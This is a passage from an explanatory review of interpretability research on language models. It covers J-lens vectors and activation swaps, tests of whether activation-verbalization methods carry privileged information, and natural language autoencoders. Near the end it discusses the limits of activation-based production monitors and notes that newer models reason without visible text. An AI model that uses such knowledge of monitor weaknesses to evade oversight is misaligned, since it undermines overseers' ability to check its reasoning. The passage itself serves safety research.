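Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency to express a concept from an effect specific to one context. Suppose we test 1,000 prompts. A unit step along one direction raises the score of "orange" by 0.5 in every prompt, while a unit step along another raises it by 5 in one prompt and has no effect in the rest. The average effects are 0.5 and 0.005, so the lens associates "orange" almost entirely with the first direction.

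The lens can show content that is absent from the model's output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in several layers. When it had to evaluate 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

To test whether these vectors control what the model reports, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of something from a category, such as sports, and then name it. The model chose soccer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors, it answered "Rugby". In a larger test, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

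They then asked how much of a concept's full representation such words account for. They recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They approximated this vector with a sum of 16 J-lens vectors. This J-lens component accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. Swapping along it moved the new item into the top five on 59% of trials, while swapping along the remainder did so on 5%.

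The team scaled both components to the same size for this comparison. If the smaller one has 6.5% of the variance, this means enlarging it about 3.8 times relative to the other. The result shows that the smaller component's direction is much more effective at equal size, but not that it would have the same effect at its natural size. The result also follows partly from the method, because the J-lens selects vectors by their average effect on outputs.

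Further tests make it less likely that the result is an artifact of the method. When the team held the relevant J-lens components at their original values throughout the model, swapping the other 93% had no effect on the answer. The small effect it had before must therefore have passed through the word-based vectors. In another test, they added the "lightning" vector while the model read a prompt about thoughts that someone might have implanted in it. The model wrote "lightning" only when it had to name the thought. A vector that merely pushed the model to produce a word would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

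The best evidence that a model can use a structure without activating its name comes from a comparison of two tasks on the same text, where the grammar required the next word to be an adjective. When the model was asked to continue the text, it produced a suitable adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the top J-lens words. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear among them as it read the passage. The model used the grammatical property in both tasks, but a J-lens search for "adjective" would have missed it in the first.

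Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-lens vectors to a global workspace, a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) responded to the consciousness comparison. Naming depends on the narrower question of whether many parts of the model use the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens vectors connect more broadly to the weights before and after them than other vectors do.

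The standard lens covers only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. An average over many contexts can also include very noisy slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) therefore grouped similar activations and calculated a separate Jacobian for each group. They combined the groups with learned weights, which mostly discarded groups that gave poor readings. With two other changes, the resulting J++ lens found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

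### Translating activations into text

A single token can convey little context, so other methods train a language model to describe activations in sentences. *LatentQA* introduced a model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations. The answering model learned from activations paired with automatically generated questions and answers.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) questioned what such answers show. A describing model can give the right answer by finding what the target model has worked out, by recovering the prompt from the activations and answering the question itself, or by combining the two. Only answers that draw on the target model's own processing give a researcher information that the prompt does not.

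They tested the method from *LatentQA* and Patchscopes on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second prompt without further training. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, with no activations.

| Model | *LatentQA* method | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
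| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations therefore gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations, and gave only this reconstruction to an ordinary language model. The language model again averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of fact. The activations evidently contained enough of the prompt to answer the questions, so a correct answer does not show that the describing model extracted anything else from them.

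Equal scores on this benchmark leave open whether the describing model used the target's knowledge. For a more decisive test, Li and colleagues used cases in which the two models had different knowledge. When the describing model had knowledge that the target lacked, it often answered from its own knowledge and in effect attributed the answer to the target. This is worse than an incomplete label, because the description can name a structure that the target does not have.

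Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are trained without correct answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models at Anthropic. In each pair, one model turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both start as copies of the target model and learn first from summaries of the passages that produced the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first model for texts that help the second rebuild the activation more accurately, while the second learns to improve its reconstructions.

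The trained pairs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, up from 30% to 40% after the initial training on summaries. Sums of J-lens vectors usually explain less than 10%. But the second model in an NLA is a large language model that can add details that usually accompany the text, so the words alone do not account for all of the 60% to 80%.

A false description can also allow accurate reconstruction. Suppose the first model writes "Louis XIV" whenever a text is about a royal dynasty, and the second learns to turn this name into the activation for dynasties in general. The reconstruction could be excellent even if no text mentioned Louis XIV. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed errors of this kind, including descriptions that named a specific king who did not appear in the text. The themes were usually right even when the details were false, and claims that recurred across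 neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

The descriptions can still have predictive value. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The team changed the rabbit and related words in the text to fit a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. The edited word predicted the change in the rhyme, but the team had to convert the whole text back into activations to produce it.

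In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's texts referred to the user as a native Russian speaker before the model had produced any Russian. This led the team to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had been left in their original languages. The descriptions could suggest where to look without being right in every detail, and the training data then provided independent confirmation.

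Anthropic runs production monitors based on methods that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider these methods reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team was moving away from its long-term effort to explain networks completely and towards work that can help safety within about 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that newer models, with Claude Mythos 5.2 given as an example, solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This also leaves less visible text against which to check a description of their activations.

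### When one word is enough

In superposition, a reading along a correctly named direction can still be ambiguous. In the three-colour code, red at half strength gives the same red reading, 0.5, as red and green together at full strength. Telling these cases apart requires the other two readings. Green and blue both read −0.25 in the first case, while green reads 0.5 and blue reads −1 in the second.

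A useful name for a direction like Hewitt's also has to include a strength, such as "task A at strength 1". Other structures need a list of parts, such as the ten directions behind modular addition. "Addition" is still a good name for what these directions do together, although it doesn't describe any one of them alone.

A single word can be enough to name a distributed structure when the rest of the model uses that structure as a unit. The swap from soccer to rugby worked without a list of neurons because later layers responded to each J-lens vector as a whole. In the grammar example, the property has a common name, "adjective", but that word did not appear in the J-lens when the model produced an adjective. Changing the "adjective" vector would therefore probably have had little effect on whether the model produced one.

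A stricter test of whether a structure works as a unit is to change it once and check whether everything that depends on it changes to match. Cohen and colleagues found that the edited facts they examined often failed this test.
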